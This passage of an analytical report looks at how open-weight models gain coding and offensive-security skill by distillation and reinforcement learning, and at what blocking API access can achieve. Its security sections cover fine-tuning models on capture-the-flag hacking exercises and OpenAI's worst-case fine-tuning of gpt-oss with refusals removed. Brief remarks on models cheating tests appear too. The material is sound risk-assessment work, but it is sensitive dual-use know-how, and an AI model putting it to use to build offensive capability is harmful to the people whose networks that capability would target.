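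| Teacher | Trained on code questions: all tests | Trained on code questions: code tests | Trained on maths questions: all tests | Trained on maths questions: maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 71.6% |
| R1 | 42.3% | 27.2% | 41.6% | 64.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 0.5% | 30.6% | 49.0% |

R1 is the stronger model, beating QwQ-32B by 9 points on a coding test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of engineering entrance exams. Yet models trained on QwQ's answers did better on average, though not in every case. Training on R1's answers to maths questions led to higher coding scores than training on QwQ's (14.9% against 10.9%), and training on R1's answers to code questions led to slightly higher science scores.

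A weaker model can teach better partly because a teacher's extra ability only shows on questions that a weaker teacher gets wrong. When both can solve a problem, the difference depends on how well the student can learn from their written solutions. Traces differ a lot in this respect. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which draws on a wider set of teachers, describes the traces of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as concise and those of R1 as more detailed. A concise trace may skip steps that a small student needs, even if a strong model doesn't. QwQ also belongs to the same family as the student, so its text may have been closer to what the student already tended to write. Guha and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately.

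Before any of this training, the Qwen model averaged about 17% on the three code tests. After training on 31,600 of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers to programming questions, it averaged 0.5%. It probably picked up some habit of length or format that kept it from submitting a working program, since it seems unlikely that the answers were bad enough to make it forget how to program.

Two other results from Guha and colleagues suggest that distillation is easier than DeepSeek's careful filtering implies. They tried many ways of removing wrong answers, and none clearly beat keeping everything. This matters for skills that a computer can't easily check, because a teacher model can still supply text where reinforcement learning lacks a reward. They also found that training on 16 answers to each question worked about as well as training on a larger number of different questions, which helps a developer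 who is short of good prompts. But the choice of questions made a large difference. The best and worst sources of programming questions were 17 points apart, and a mixture of the two best sources beat a mixture of 16 by about 5 points.

The finished dataset, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples, all with answers from QwQ-32B. The 7B model the team trained on it averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for R1's own 7B student. Some of this lead comes from the larger dataset and a different starting model, and some may come from how the models were tested. Guha and colleagues measured R1's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. The OpenThoughts3 model scored 53.7% on that test, which is 20.5 points above the first figure and 4.6 above the second.

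The same comparison covers the combination that DeepSeek left out, distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Two other groups had run reinforcement learning on R1's 7B student, and their models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9% and 51.6%, a gain of 9 or 10 points over the student. Better training text added slightly more without any reinforcement learning. At this size, at least, imitation alone could still improve models in 2025.

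### Olmo 3 and the point where imitation stops helping

The next link is unusually easy to trace because the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, publishes the training data of its Olmo models along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists 2.25 million examples in the fine-tuning data for the 32B reasoning model. About 940,000 of them, or 42%, use questions from OpenThoughts3. The Olmo team kept QwQ-32B's finished traces for these questions and had QwQ complete the ones that had broken off. QwQ also wrote solutions to Python problems for another 467,000 examples, and R1 wrote most of the replies for general chat and safety.

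Closed models played only a minor part in this chain. OpenThoughts used small GPT models to pick out hard questions, and the Olmo team used GPT-4.1 to write test cases for Python solutions. The reasoning traces came from open-weight teachers. Some had unwanted features, so the Olmo team filtered out traces that named other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values.

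After this round of fine-tuning, the team trained Olmo further on traces from Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, but this made Olmo worse. Ettinger and colleagues took this as a sign that Olmo had learned nearly all it could by imitation. They got more out of the same traces by pairing each one with an answer to the same question from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters, then training Olmo to prefer the better answer in each pair. This method, called preference tuning, meant that Olmo could learn from the difference between good and bad reasoning and no longer had to reproduce the good trace word for word. The team used reinforcement learning for the final stage of training.

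For the 7B version, the scores after each stage were as follows.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% |

Nearly all of the later gain in coding came from preference tuning, and so from an open teacher whose text was no longer useful for plain imitation. Reinforcement learning mostly improved other skills, but it came after preference tuning and might have contributed more without it.

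The largest model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, had a much longer reinforcement learning run of 2,300 steps and was still improving when the team ran out of compute. On AIME 2025 it scored 78.1%, compared with 56.3% for R1's 32B student and 70.9% for Qwen3-32B. On the team's selection of LiveCodeBench problems it scored 83.3%, compared with 79.5% for R1's student and 90.2% for Qwen3-32B. Olmo was trained on text from open models, including Qwen3-32B, so it had overtaken one of its teachers in mathematics but not in programming.

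### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Olmo's developers have a small budget, but the American company Thinking Machines also used an open teacher, for a model about 30 times larger than Olmo. In February 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot described its model in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and published the weights so that others could refine and deploy it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of training Inkling, which it released on 15 July.

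Thinking Machines trained Inkling's base model itself, on 45 trillion tokens. It then fine-tuned the model on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, as a warm start for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used more than 30 million attempts, about six times as many as R1-Zero's. The company says the warm start took a small fraction of the compute, but it published no results from a run without one, so outsiders can't tell how much the warm start mattered.

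| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 50.7% | 54.3% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2% | 46.0% | 54.7% | 64.5% |

These are the company's figures, and some combine results from different test setups. Inkling did slightly better than Kimi K2.5 at repairing software, clearly better at command-line work, and worse on an exam of expert knowledge. It was behind GLM-5.2, the best open model in the comparison, and far behind the closed Claude Fable 5.

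Developers could in turn train other models on the outputs of the Inkling models, passing on any skill that Kimi K2.5 owed to a closed model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Inkling carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Thinking Machines suggests using Inkling-Small, a cheaper version that scores nearly as well on most tests, to generate synthetic data for other models. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small's weights are now public too.

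### What a cascade carries past an API block

API limits do not apply to a model whose weights are public. Anyone can distill from it by any method, including those that need the teacher's probabilities, and nobody can later cut off access. Once one open-weight model has a skill, blocking API access to other models cannot stop people from distilling that skill.

Skill doesn't always fade as it passes from model to model. R1's 32B student kept 87% of R1's LiveCodeBench score, and if every step lost as much, a model three steps down would have about 65% of the original score. But the OpenThoughts model beat R1's student of the same size, Olmo 3.1 overtook Qwen3-32B on one test, and Inkling outscored Kimi K2.5 on several. Much of the loss in DeepSeek's table occurs because the student is much smaller than R1, and a developer who trains a student as large as the teacher avoids that part of the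 loss. Each of the later developers also added something, such as better questions, a new base model or more reinforcement learning. The cases therefore show that developers can make up the losses, but they don't show that pure copying would preserve a skill over many steps.

Distillation through text also loses any skill that the teacher wasn't asked to demonstrate, and this loss may matter more for hacking. DeepSeek's 804,745 samples cover mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks, and the OpenThoughts data cover mathematics, code and science. Neither set has a category for finding or exploiting flaws in software. A model trained on these data might get better at programming, and so indirectly at hacking, but it would have no examples of an exploit or of moving from one machine to the next. To pass on an open model's offensive skill, someone has to give that model security tasks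 and keep the traces.

The first open teacher also limits its students, though not rigidly. None of R1's students matched R1 through imitation alone, and Olmo stopped improving with more traces. Reinforcement learning lifted Olmo and Inkling above a teacher on some tests, but neither came near the best closed models of its time. The limit rises mainly because better open teachers keep appearing. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the project's follow-up on models that use tools, reports a combined score of 63.2 for Kimi K2.5, compared with 39.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model from 2025.

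A cascade begins only once an open-weight model has the skill, which is too late to shorten the cyber lag at that level. It does shorten the time until many other models have the skill, including small ones that an attacker can run cheaply and privately. It could also shorten the lag at the next level, because all other open developers can use each strong open model as a free warm start for their own reinforcement learning.

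An API block can therefore delay only the first open model, and the length of the delay depends on whether that model needs a closed teacher. R1-Zero is evidence that it may not, at least where a program can check the answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without training on any worked solutions.

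## Coding agents trained by reinforcement learning on tested tasks

R1-Zero learned from problems with short answers, but a model repairing real software has to search through thousands of files, run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. Since 2025 open developers have extended reinforcement learning to models that work through tools in this way, which they call agents, by turning software projects into training environments. The feedback comes from test suites, which anyone can run, so closed developers cannot withhold it. An attack on a network also consists of commands and results, so the same training method could apply to hacking.

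### How a bug report becomes a training task

The raw material is the public history of open-source projects. After a programmer fixes a bug, the record usually contains the bug report, the code before and after the fix, and any tests the programmer added. A developer can turn this record into an environment in four steps:

1. Restore the code to its state before the fix and pack it into a container, an isolated environment with all the software the project needs, which a program can start, copy and delete.
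2. Run the project's tests on the code with and without the fix. Tests that fail without it and pass with it detect the bug. Tests that pass both times detect damage to other features.
3. Give the model the bug report and tools for running commands and editing files, but keep the bug-detecting tests hidden.
4. When the model submits its work, run both sets of tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

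Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the programmer who fixes it adds a test that creates an event on that date. A model could stop the crash by rejecting every date in February, but older tests would then fail and the model would get no reward.

Old code is often hard to get running, and Z.ai automated the setup for its GLM-5 model. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company's software determines how to install each project, builds the container and finds the test commands, and a language model writes the code that interprets the test results. Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments this way from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. It also used language models to create thousands of command-line tasks, write tests for them and check for shortcuts that would let a model pass without doing the work.

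### DeepSWE

DeepSWE is a good example of how much a model can learn from tests alone. The cloud company Together AI and the Agentica project released it in July 2025, and Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes the training. The team started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B and used no solutions from a teacher model. They trained it on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection of environments. They left out tasks from any project that appears in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-repair benchmark they used to measure the results.

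At each training step the model made 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks, which required 512 containers at once. The team used a variant of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the other seven and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29.

The team also excluded attempts that ran out of time, steps or context, even if their code passed the tests. A model might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until time ran out, and rewarding that attempt would reinforce the unrelated edits as well as the fix. Excluding such attempts prevented or delayed a collapse in training.

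The final run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 9,216 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for R1, that would cost about $18,000, excluding the processors that ran the containers and any earlier experiments. Over 200 training steps, or about 100,000 attempts, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. It solved 71% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, and a system that picked the most promising of the 16 solved 59%.

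Qwen3-32B could already reason at length and repair almost a quarter of the bugs when the team began what it calls training from scratch. The model improved only a little when the team trained it with its reasoning mode switched off. DeepSWE therefore shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a model that already reasons, in this case one supplied by Alibaba.

Other groups have fine-tuned the same model on the outputs of stronger open-weight models. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* used Qwen3-Coder-480B to generate 258,000 attempts at 51,000 tasks and kept 155,000 that passed the tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* used 100,000 attempts by GLM-4.7.

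| Training added to Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% to 29%, depending on the test setup | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks (DeepSWE) | 42.2% | 4.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 attempts by GLM-4.7 | 54.0% | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 155,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | not reported |

For a model of this size, imitating a good open teacher worked better than a short run of reinforcement learning, as it had in DeepSeek's comparison on contest problems. The comparison favors the fine-tuned models, though, because they had far more data and their teachers came out later. The Terminal-Bench column may matter more for hacking. DeepSWE became much better at repairing Python projects but didn't improve at general command-line work, so skill learned in one kind of environment doesn't necessarily carry over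 to another.

### Why a warm start matters

A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. When the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With groups of 8 and batches of 64 tasks, as in DeepSWE, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Such groups in a batch of 64 |
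|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 4.9 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 21.5 |
| 23% | 87.6% | 56.1 |

At a 0.1% success rate, about 60% of the batches would contain no success, and the developer would pay for 512 attempts from which the model learned nothing. A warm start that raises the rate to 5% makes useful groups 42 times as common. To get the same share of useful groups without it, the developer would need about 410 attempts per task instead of 8. The advantage is largest for tasks that the model almost never solves, and it shrinks as training succeeds, because each success makes the next one more likely.

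DeepSWE's developers had this problem with two other collections of tasks. The model often failed every attempt at a task and improved little. They got better results with R2E-Gym, which they say offers problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* directly tests the effect of a warm start on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's average score on three agent benchmarks from 2.7% to 3.6%, a gain of 0.9 points. Fine-tuning on GLM-4.7's work first raised the score to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then added 6.6 points, bringing it to 21.7%. The formula can't explain the whole difference between the two gains. Before training, Qwen3-8B repaired 5.3% of the bugs in one of the benchmarks, so a third of groups should have contained a success. *OpenThoughts-Agent* points to the model's poor command of the tools, which fine-tuning also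 improves.

The researchers found, however, that reinforcement learning helped lightly fine-tuned models more than heavily fine-tuned ones. DeepSWE's developers had a more extreme result when they first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the work of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The fine-tuned models scored slightly below 40%, almost as high as DeepSWE, but 100 steps of reinforcement learning then brought no improvement. The developers reported this failure without investigating its cause. One possible explanation is that heavy imitation makes a model's attempts too similar, since a group of eight attempts that all pass or all fail provides no training signal.

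A warm start can also come from an open-weight model, such as GLM-4.7. A developer without any teacher can begin with easier tasks, or can let the model make many attempts, fine-tune it on the few that pass the tests, and repeat. This takes more computing.

### Does reinforcement learning add new skills?

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. With one attempt, the trained models beat the base models they came from. With hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Training made successful approaches more frequent but narrowed the range of approaches the models tried. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, let models solve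 problems they couldn't solve before.

Others disputed this. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some that the starting model had failed on every attempt. They suggested that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure. A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem will sometimes guess the right number after faulty reasoning, and when they counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the trained models still outperformed the starting models. This objection is weaker for code, because a guess rarely passes a good test suite.

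For the cyber lag, the distinction matters mainly for skills that an open model never shows at all. If Yue and colleagues are right, developers need a teacher or some other kind of new data to add those skills. A model that already succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so by Yue's measure it probably has the skill. But AISI's tests would show a success rate of almost zero, and an attacker would usually give up or set off an alarm long before the first success. If training raises the rate to 50%, defenders in practice face a new capability.

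### What open developers say about their training

Several developers of open-weight models now use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, which they then merge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process for DeepSeek's V4 models. DeepSeek fine-tunes each specialist on examples from one field, such as mathematics, coding or tool use, and then trains it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It then combines more than ten specialists into one model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which each specialist scores the final model's answers in its own field. For the previous version, V3.2, DeepSeek used a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks instead of this distillation.

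If $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution, $q_i$ that of specialist $i$ and $w_i$ the weight DeepSeek gives to that specialist, the training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \parallel q_i)$$

This is the KL divergence from student to teacher, the opposite direction from $L_{\text{match}}$. In the earlier example, the teacher gave the signs `<`, `<=` and `!=` probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the student gave them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. For these probabilities, the divergence is about 0.24. A method that needs less computation scores only the sign the student writes, using the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The score is +0.56 for `<`, −0.47 for `<=` and −1.39 for `!=`. Weighted by the student's probabilities, the scores average −0.24, the negative of the divergence, but a single score can be far from that average. DeepSeek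 says this noise often makes training unstable, so it computes the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. A closed model could not serve as the teacher through an ordinary API, which doesn't return probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Z.ai uses the less compute-intensive method, distillation, at the end of GLM-5's training, with earlier versions of the model as the teachers. It had trained the model on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general conversation. Each stage can erode skills learned in the one before, and the distillation restores them. Because the teacher scores every token, the model needs only one attempt per prompt, whereas the reasoning stage used 32.

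The practice has spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained this way. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists in which each prompt goes to only one specialist, so adding more does not increase the total compute used by the teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that its merged model equals or beats the best specialist in most fields. But *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which a student model ended up worse than it began because nobody had checked whether its teachers were competent.

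On-policy distillation works best when teacher and student are of similar size. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) tested a student with 1.7 billion parameters on agent tasks. With teachers of the same size, on-policy distillation and fine-tuning on the teachers' text both recovered more than 96% of the teachers' skill. With teachers of 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% and on-policy distillation only 73.3%. But fine-tuning on the larger teachers' text also lowered the student's scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. This suggests that fine-tuning on a much stronger model's text can transfer a particular skill very well while weakening the student's other skills.

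DeepSeek says that one of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated environments such as containers) at once. Z.ai's system runs more than 1,000 attempts at once, about twice as many as DeepSWE's 512. DeepSeek's figure counts sandboxes and Z.ai's counts attempts, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. Moonshot was already training in both real and synthetic environments for *Kimi K2* (2025). According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot opens its Kimi K3 report by arguing that open developers have quickly scaled up reinforcement learning and long agent runs but have barely increased the size of their models.

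The companies say much less about their data. *OpenThoughts-Agent* points out that DeepSeek's paper on V4 has more than 50 pages on the model's design and training but only two paragraphs on its training data. DeepSeek fine-tunes each specialist on what it calls high-quality data before reinforcement learning starts, but its paper doesn't say who or what wrote those examples. If some came from a closed model, the specialists would pass what they learned from it to the merged model.

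Z.ai says it used closed models to select mathematics and science problems for reinforcement learning. It chose problems that its earlier GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. A problem that no model can solve may be faulty, so a stronger model's correct answer is evidence that the problem is sound. Z.ai needed to know only whether the closed model's answer was right, so hiding the model's reasoning would not have prevented this use.

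### How much is a frontier teacher worth?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether smaller companies can make up for having less computing by inventing better methods, copying published ones or distilling. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch thinks distillation has the most potential to narrow the gap, since large companies can also invent and copy. It estimates, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a given level of skill with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less.

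The evidence is thin, as Epoch acknowledges:

- R1's students match the scores of models that used far more computing in their initial training, but the saving varies from several-fold on GPQA Diamond to a factor of hundreds or more on a set of mathematics problems.
- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch treats this factor of six as an upper bound.
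- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Fewer tokens and fewer parameters don't translate directly into less computing, and distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. OpenAI also has complete access to its own models, which an outside distiller lacks. Epoch says that R1's student models learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them only on text, which an outside distiller can get from an API. On this point, Epoch's evidence is more relevant than Epoch thinks.

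If closed developers' effective computing, which combines more hardware with better methods, grows tenfold each year, a threefold saving in computing would be worth roughly log 3 / log 10 = 0.48 years, or almost six months. If the growth were only fourfold, it would be worth more than nine months. Both growth rates are assumptions, and computing isn't the only cause of the lag. But if Epoch is even roughly right about the size of the effect, distillation could be worth as much time as the whole measured gap.

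Lambert thinks distillation's value is lower, and falling as reinforcement learning grows. He argues that having a top closed model score the attempts during reinforcement learning would be too expensive and wouldn't help much, because such scores are unreliable. The newest closed models also arrive too late to be useful teachers, so he thinks Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

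His other argument is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *OpenThoughts-Agent* supports this for agents. The researchers had five models solve the same kinds of tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set of attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but was the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for the student of GLM-4.7 and 18.6% for that of Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models. If open models teach at least as well as closed ones, cutting off access to closed models would do little to hold back open developers. But OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, which may explain part of the result. A closed teacher whose full reasoning was visible might have done much better.

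A teacher model's text doesn't solve the hardest problems in reinforcement learning, which are building varied environments, preventing models from cheating the tests and running training across thousands of processors. Human experts can also write worked examples, as they already do for American companies, though distillation is cheaper and faster. R1-Zero was trained without any worked solutions, and Microsoft has since emphasised that it trained a reasoning model without traces from other models. Neither case fully rules out distillation, because text from other companies' models is now common on the web and so in the data used for initial training.

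The two sides disagree less than the estimates suggest. Epoch agrees that distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects a closed teacher to help where closed models are far ahead. The warm-start calculation suggests that a closed teacher would save the most time on tasks that open models almost never solve and for which no open teacher exists. The later steps of a long network attack, where GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's tests, may fit that description, but ordinary coding no longer does.

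Settling the matter would require training copies of one large base model with the same environments and reinforcement learning, but giving each copy a different warm start: one from a closed teacher, one from an open teacher and one from the model's own successes. No developer has published such an experiment at the scale of GLM-5 or DeepSeek V4.

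## Open models trained on security exercises

Several teams have run smaller experiments of this kind on security tasks, either fine-tuning open-weight models on solved hacking exercises or letting them practise with automatic scoring. Training on a few hundred solved examples from open-weight teacher models raised one mid-sized model's score by ten points. The evidence of improvement on long attacks is much weaker, and skill at ordinary coding only partly substitutes for security training.

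### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

The early experiments used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, where the goal is to find a secret string called the flag. Competitors often publish writeups of their solutions, but organisers seldom keep the target systems running, so developers have few live systems on which to train models.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got round this by simulating the target systems. The team, from Monash University and Amazon, collected 6,188 writeups from 543 competitions, leaving out those used in its tests. Two copies of DeepSeek's open-weight V3-0324 then acted out each solution. One played the competitor and was given only the challenge. The other played the computer and was given the writeup and the flag. It generated plausible output for each command and could give a short hint when the competitor got stuck. The team kept the 9,464 sessions that ended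 with the right flag, passed several checks and were short enough to train on.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same team also tried real systems. The team packed 658 challenges from a teaching archive into containers and had two teacher models, V3-0324 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, attempt them. Where a writeup existed, the teacher could read it as a hint, which the team then deleted from the training text. The team kept at most two successes per challenge, which left 486 solutions to 274 challenges.

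Both projects fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without reinforcement learning, and tested it on the same 323 challenges.

| Test | Qwen3-32B before training | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 examples) | After CTF-Dojo (486 examples) | DeepSeek V3-0324 (a teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school level (91 challenges) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| University level (192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Professional level (40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
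| All 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 30.3% |

CTF-Dojo produced 87% of Cyber-Zero's gain with a twentieth of the examples. Solutions that had worked on a real system apparently helped far more per example than simulated ones, although the two sets also differ in their challenges and teacher models.

Both students scored higher overall than their shared teacher, V3-0324. This is possible because much of the knowledge came from human solutions in the writeups. The students never saw the writeups, but the hints carried part of that knowledge into the training text. The students scored ten points lower than the teacher on the professional challenges, but there are only 40 of these, so the difference is four challenges.

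Neither project used a closed model as a teacher, so blocking API access to those models would not have affected this work. Zhuo and colleagues say they avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on distillation. The CTF-Dojo model still came within about five percentage points of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 37.2%.

### Coding skill and security skill

The Cyber-Zero tests included SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model specialised in repairing software. It solved 12.7% of the challenges, compared with 23.2% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without that specialisation. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the skills needed for debugging and code completion don't transfer to security.

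That conclusion seems too strong. Training on the Cyber-Zero examples removed nearly all of the difference, with the software specialist reaching 26.3% and the other model 27.9%. The smaller specialist had failed to follow basic instructions, which suggests that its earlier training had tied it to one way of working. The two papers also label the same scores differently. Cyber-Zero attributes the 23.2% to Qwen2.5-Instruct, while CTF-Dojo attributes it to Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the coding model that SWE-agent-LM was made from. If the second label is right, training on software repair nearly halved the model's security score.

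Other comparisons also show little benefit from specialising in code. Qwen3-Coder solved 24.5% of the challenges, barely more than the general-purpose Qwen3-32B did before its security training. *TOSSS* (2026) tested whether models choose secure code over vulnerable code, and found that models optimised for programming don't necessarily do well, though one did much better than a larger general model from the same company.

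Transfer in the opposite direction looks stronger. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns public vulnerability reports into working practice environments. A public report is often only a few lines long, so one AI agent gathers the details, others build the vulnerable system and write the tests, and scripts confirm that the flaw is present before the repair and gone after it. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a few thousand recorded attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 in more than 1,000 of these environments. The model's success rate at repairing recent vulnerabilities rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, and its score on general command-line tasks rose from 12.5% to 31.3%.

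DeepSWE, by contrast, learned to repair Python projects without getting better at command-line work. Repairing a vulnerable website may involve the server, database and settings as well as the code, so the security training probably exercised a wider range of skills. The two projects also used different methods, and the use of Opus 4.5 may have mattered more than the choice of tasks. Still, the result makes it hard to clearly separate security training from general agent training.

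### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tried to find out how good at hacking a determined attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expertise in training models and at least a million dollars for computing. They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods on 264 CTF challenges, giving it a command line and a web browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions to prevent cheating.

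After training on security exercises, gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, then OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. Removing refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused these tasks.

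OpenAI also tried distillation, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions by an internal precursor to o3. In a second version, gpt-oss first rephrased each message. Neither version helped. This is direct evidence against the value of a stronger teacher, and OpenAI faced none of the access limits that an outside distiller would.

CTF-Dojo's training examples came from 274 challenges, close to OpenAI's 264, so the amount of practice can't easily explain why Qwen3-32B gained ten points and gpt-oss almost nothing. The difference between the starting models is a better explanation. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a little more practice didn't fix these problems.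 Qwen3-32B had more left to learn of the basic skills an agent needs.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that even the adversarially trained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had reason to welcome that result because it wanted to release the model, but it also had better training methods than most attackers. The finding applies only to one model at one time, and within a year Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed a harder range than any of these.

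Repeated attempts could make up for some of the missing skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated from scores with fewer attempts that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker working on a live network probably could not.

### What a closed teacher adds

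Nobody has yet published a comparison of warm starts for a very large model, but *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It trained the same open-weight students separately on the work of a closed teacher and on the work of an open one. The largest student, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was its own open teacher, so its open-teacher arm shows how much a model can gain from its own successes.

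The team, from the US standards agency NIST and two universities, had to create its own training tasks because real vulnerabilities with working test environments are scarce. It had AI agents insert new vulnerabilities into 80 open-source projects. An inserted flaw counted only if the project still passed its ordinary tests and a demonstration input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met these conditions. The teacher models then tried to repair the flaws, and the student models were trained on the successful repairs.

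| Student | Before training | Trained on work by Gemma 4 31B (880 examples) | Trained on work by GPT-5.4-mini (1,194 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

The scores are success rates on 150 repair tasks, of which GPT-5.4-mini itself solved 74.0%. The largest student gained 6.7 points from training on its own successes and 14.7 from training on the closed teacher's, so nearly half of the gain was available without a closed model. The 8-point difference amounts to 12 tasks, and some of it may be due to the closed teacher's larger set of examples. Doubling the 12B student's training examples from 440 to 880 added almost 4 points.

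The two smaller students did about as well with either teacher. A stronger teacher may help only a student capable enough to learn from it. Training on a very small dataset can make a student worse. After training on 220 examples, the 12B student scored 3.6%, less than half its score before training.

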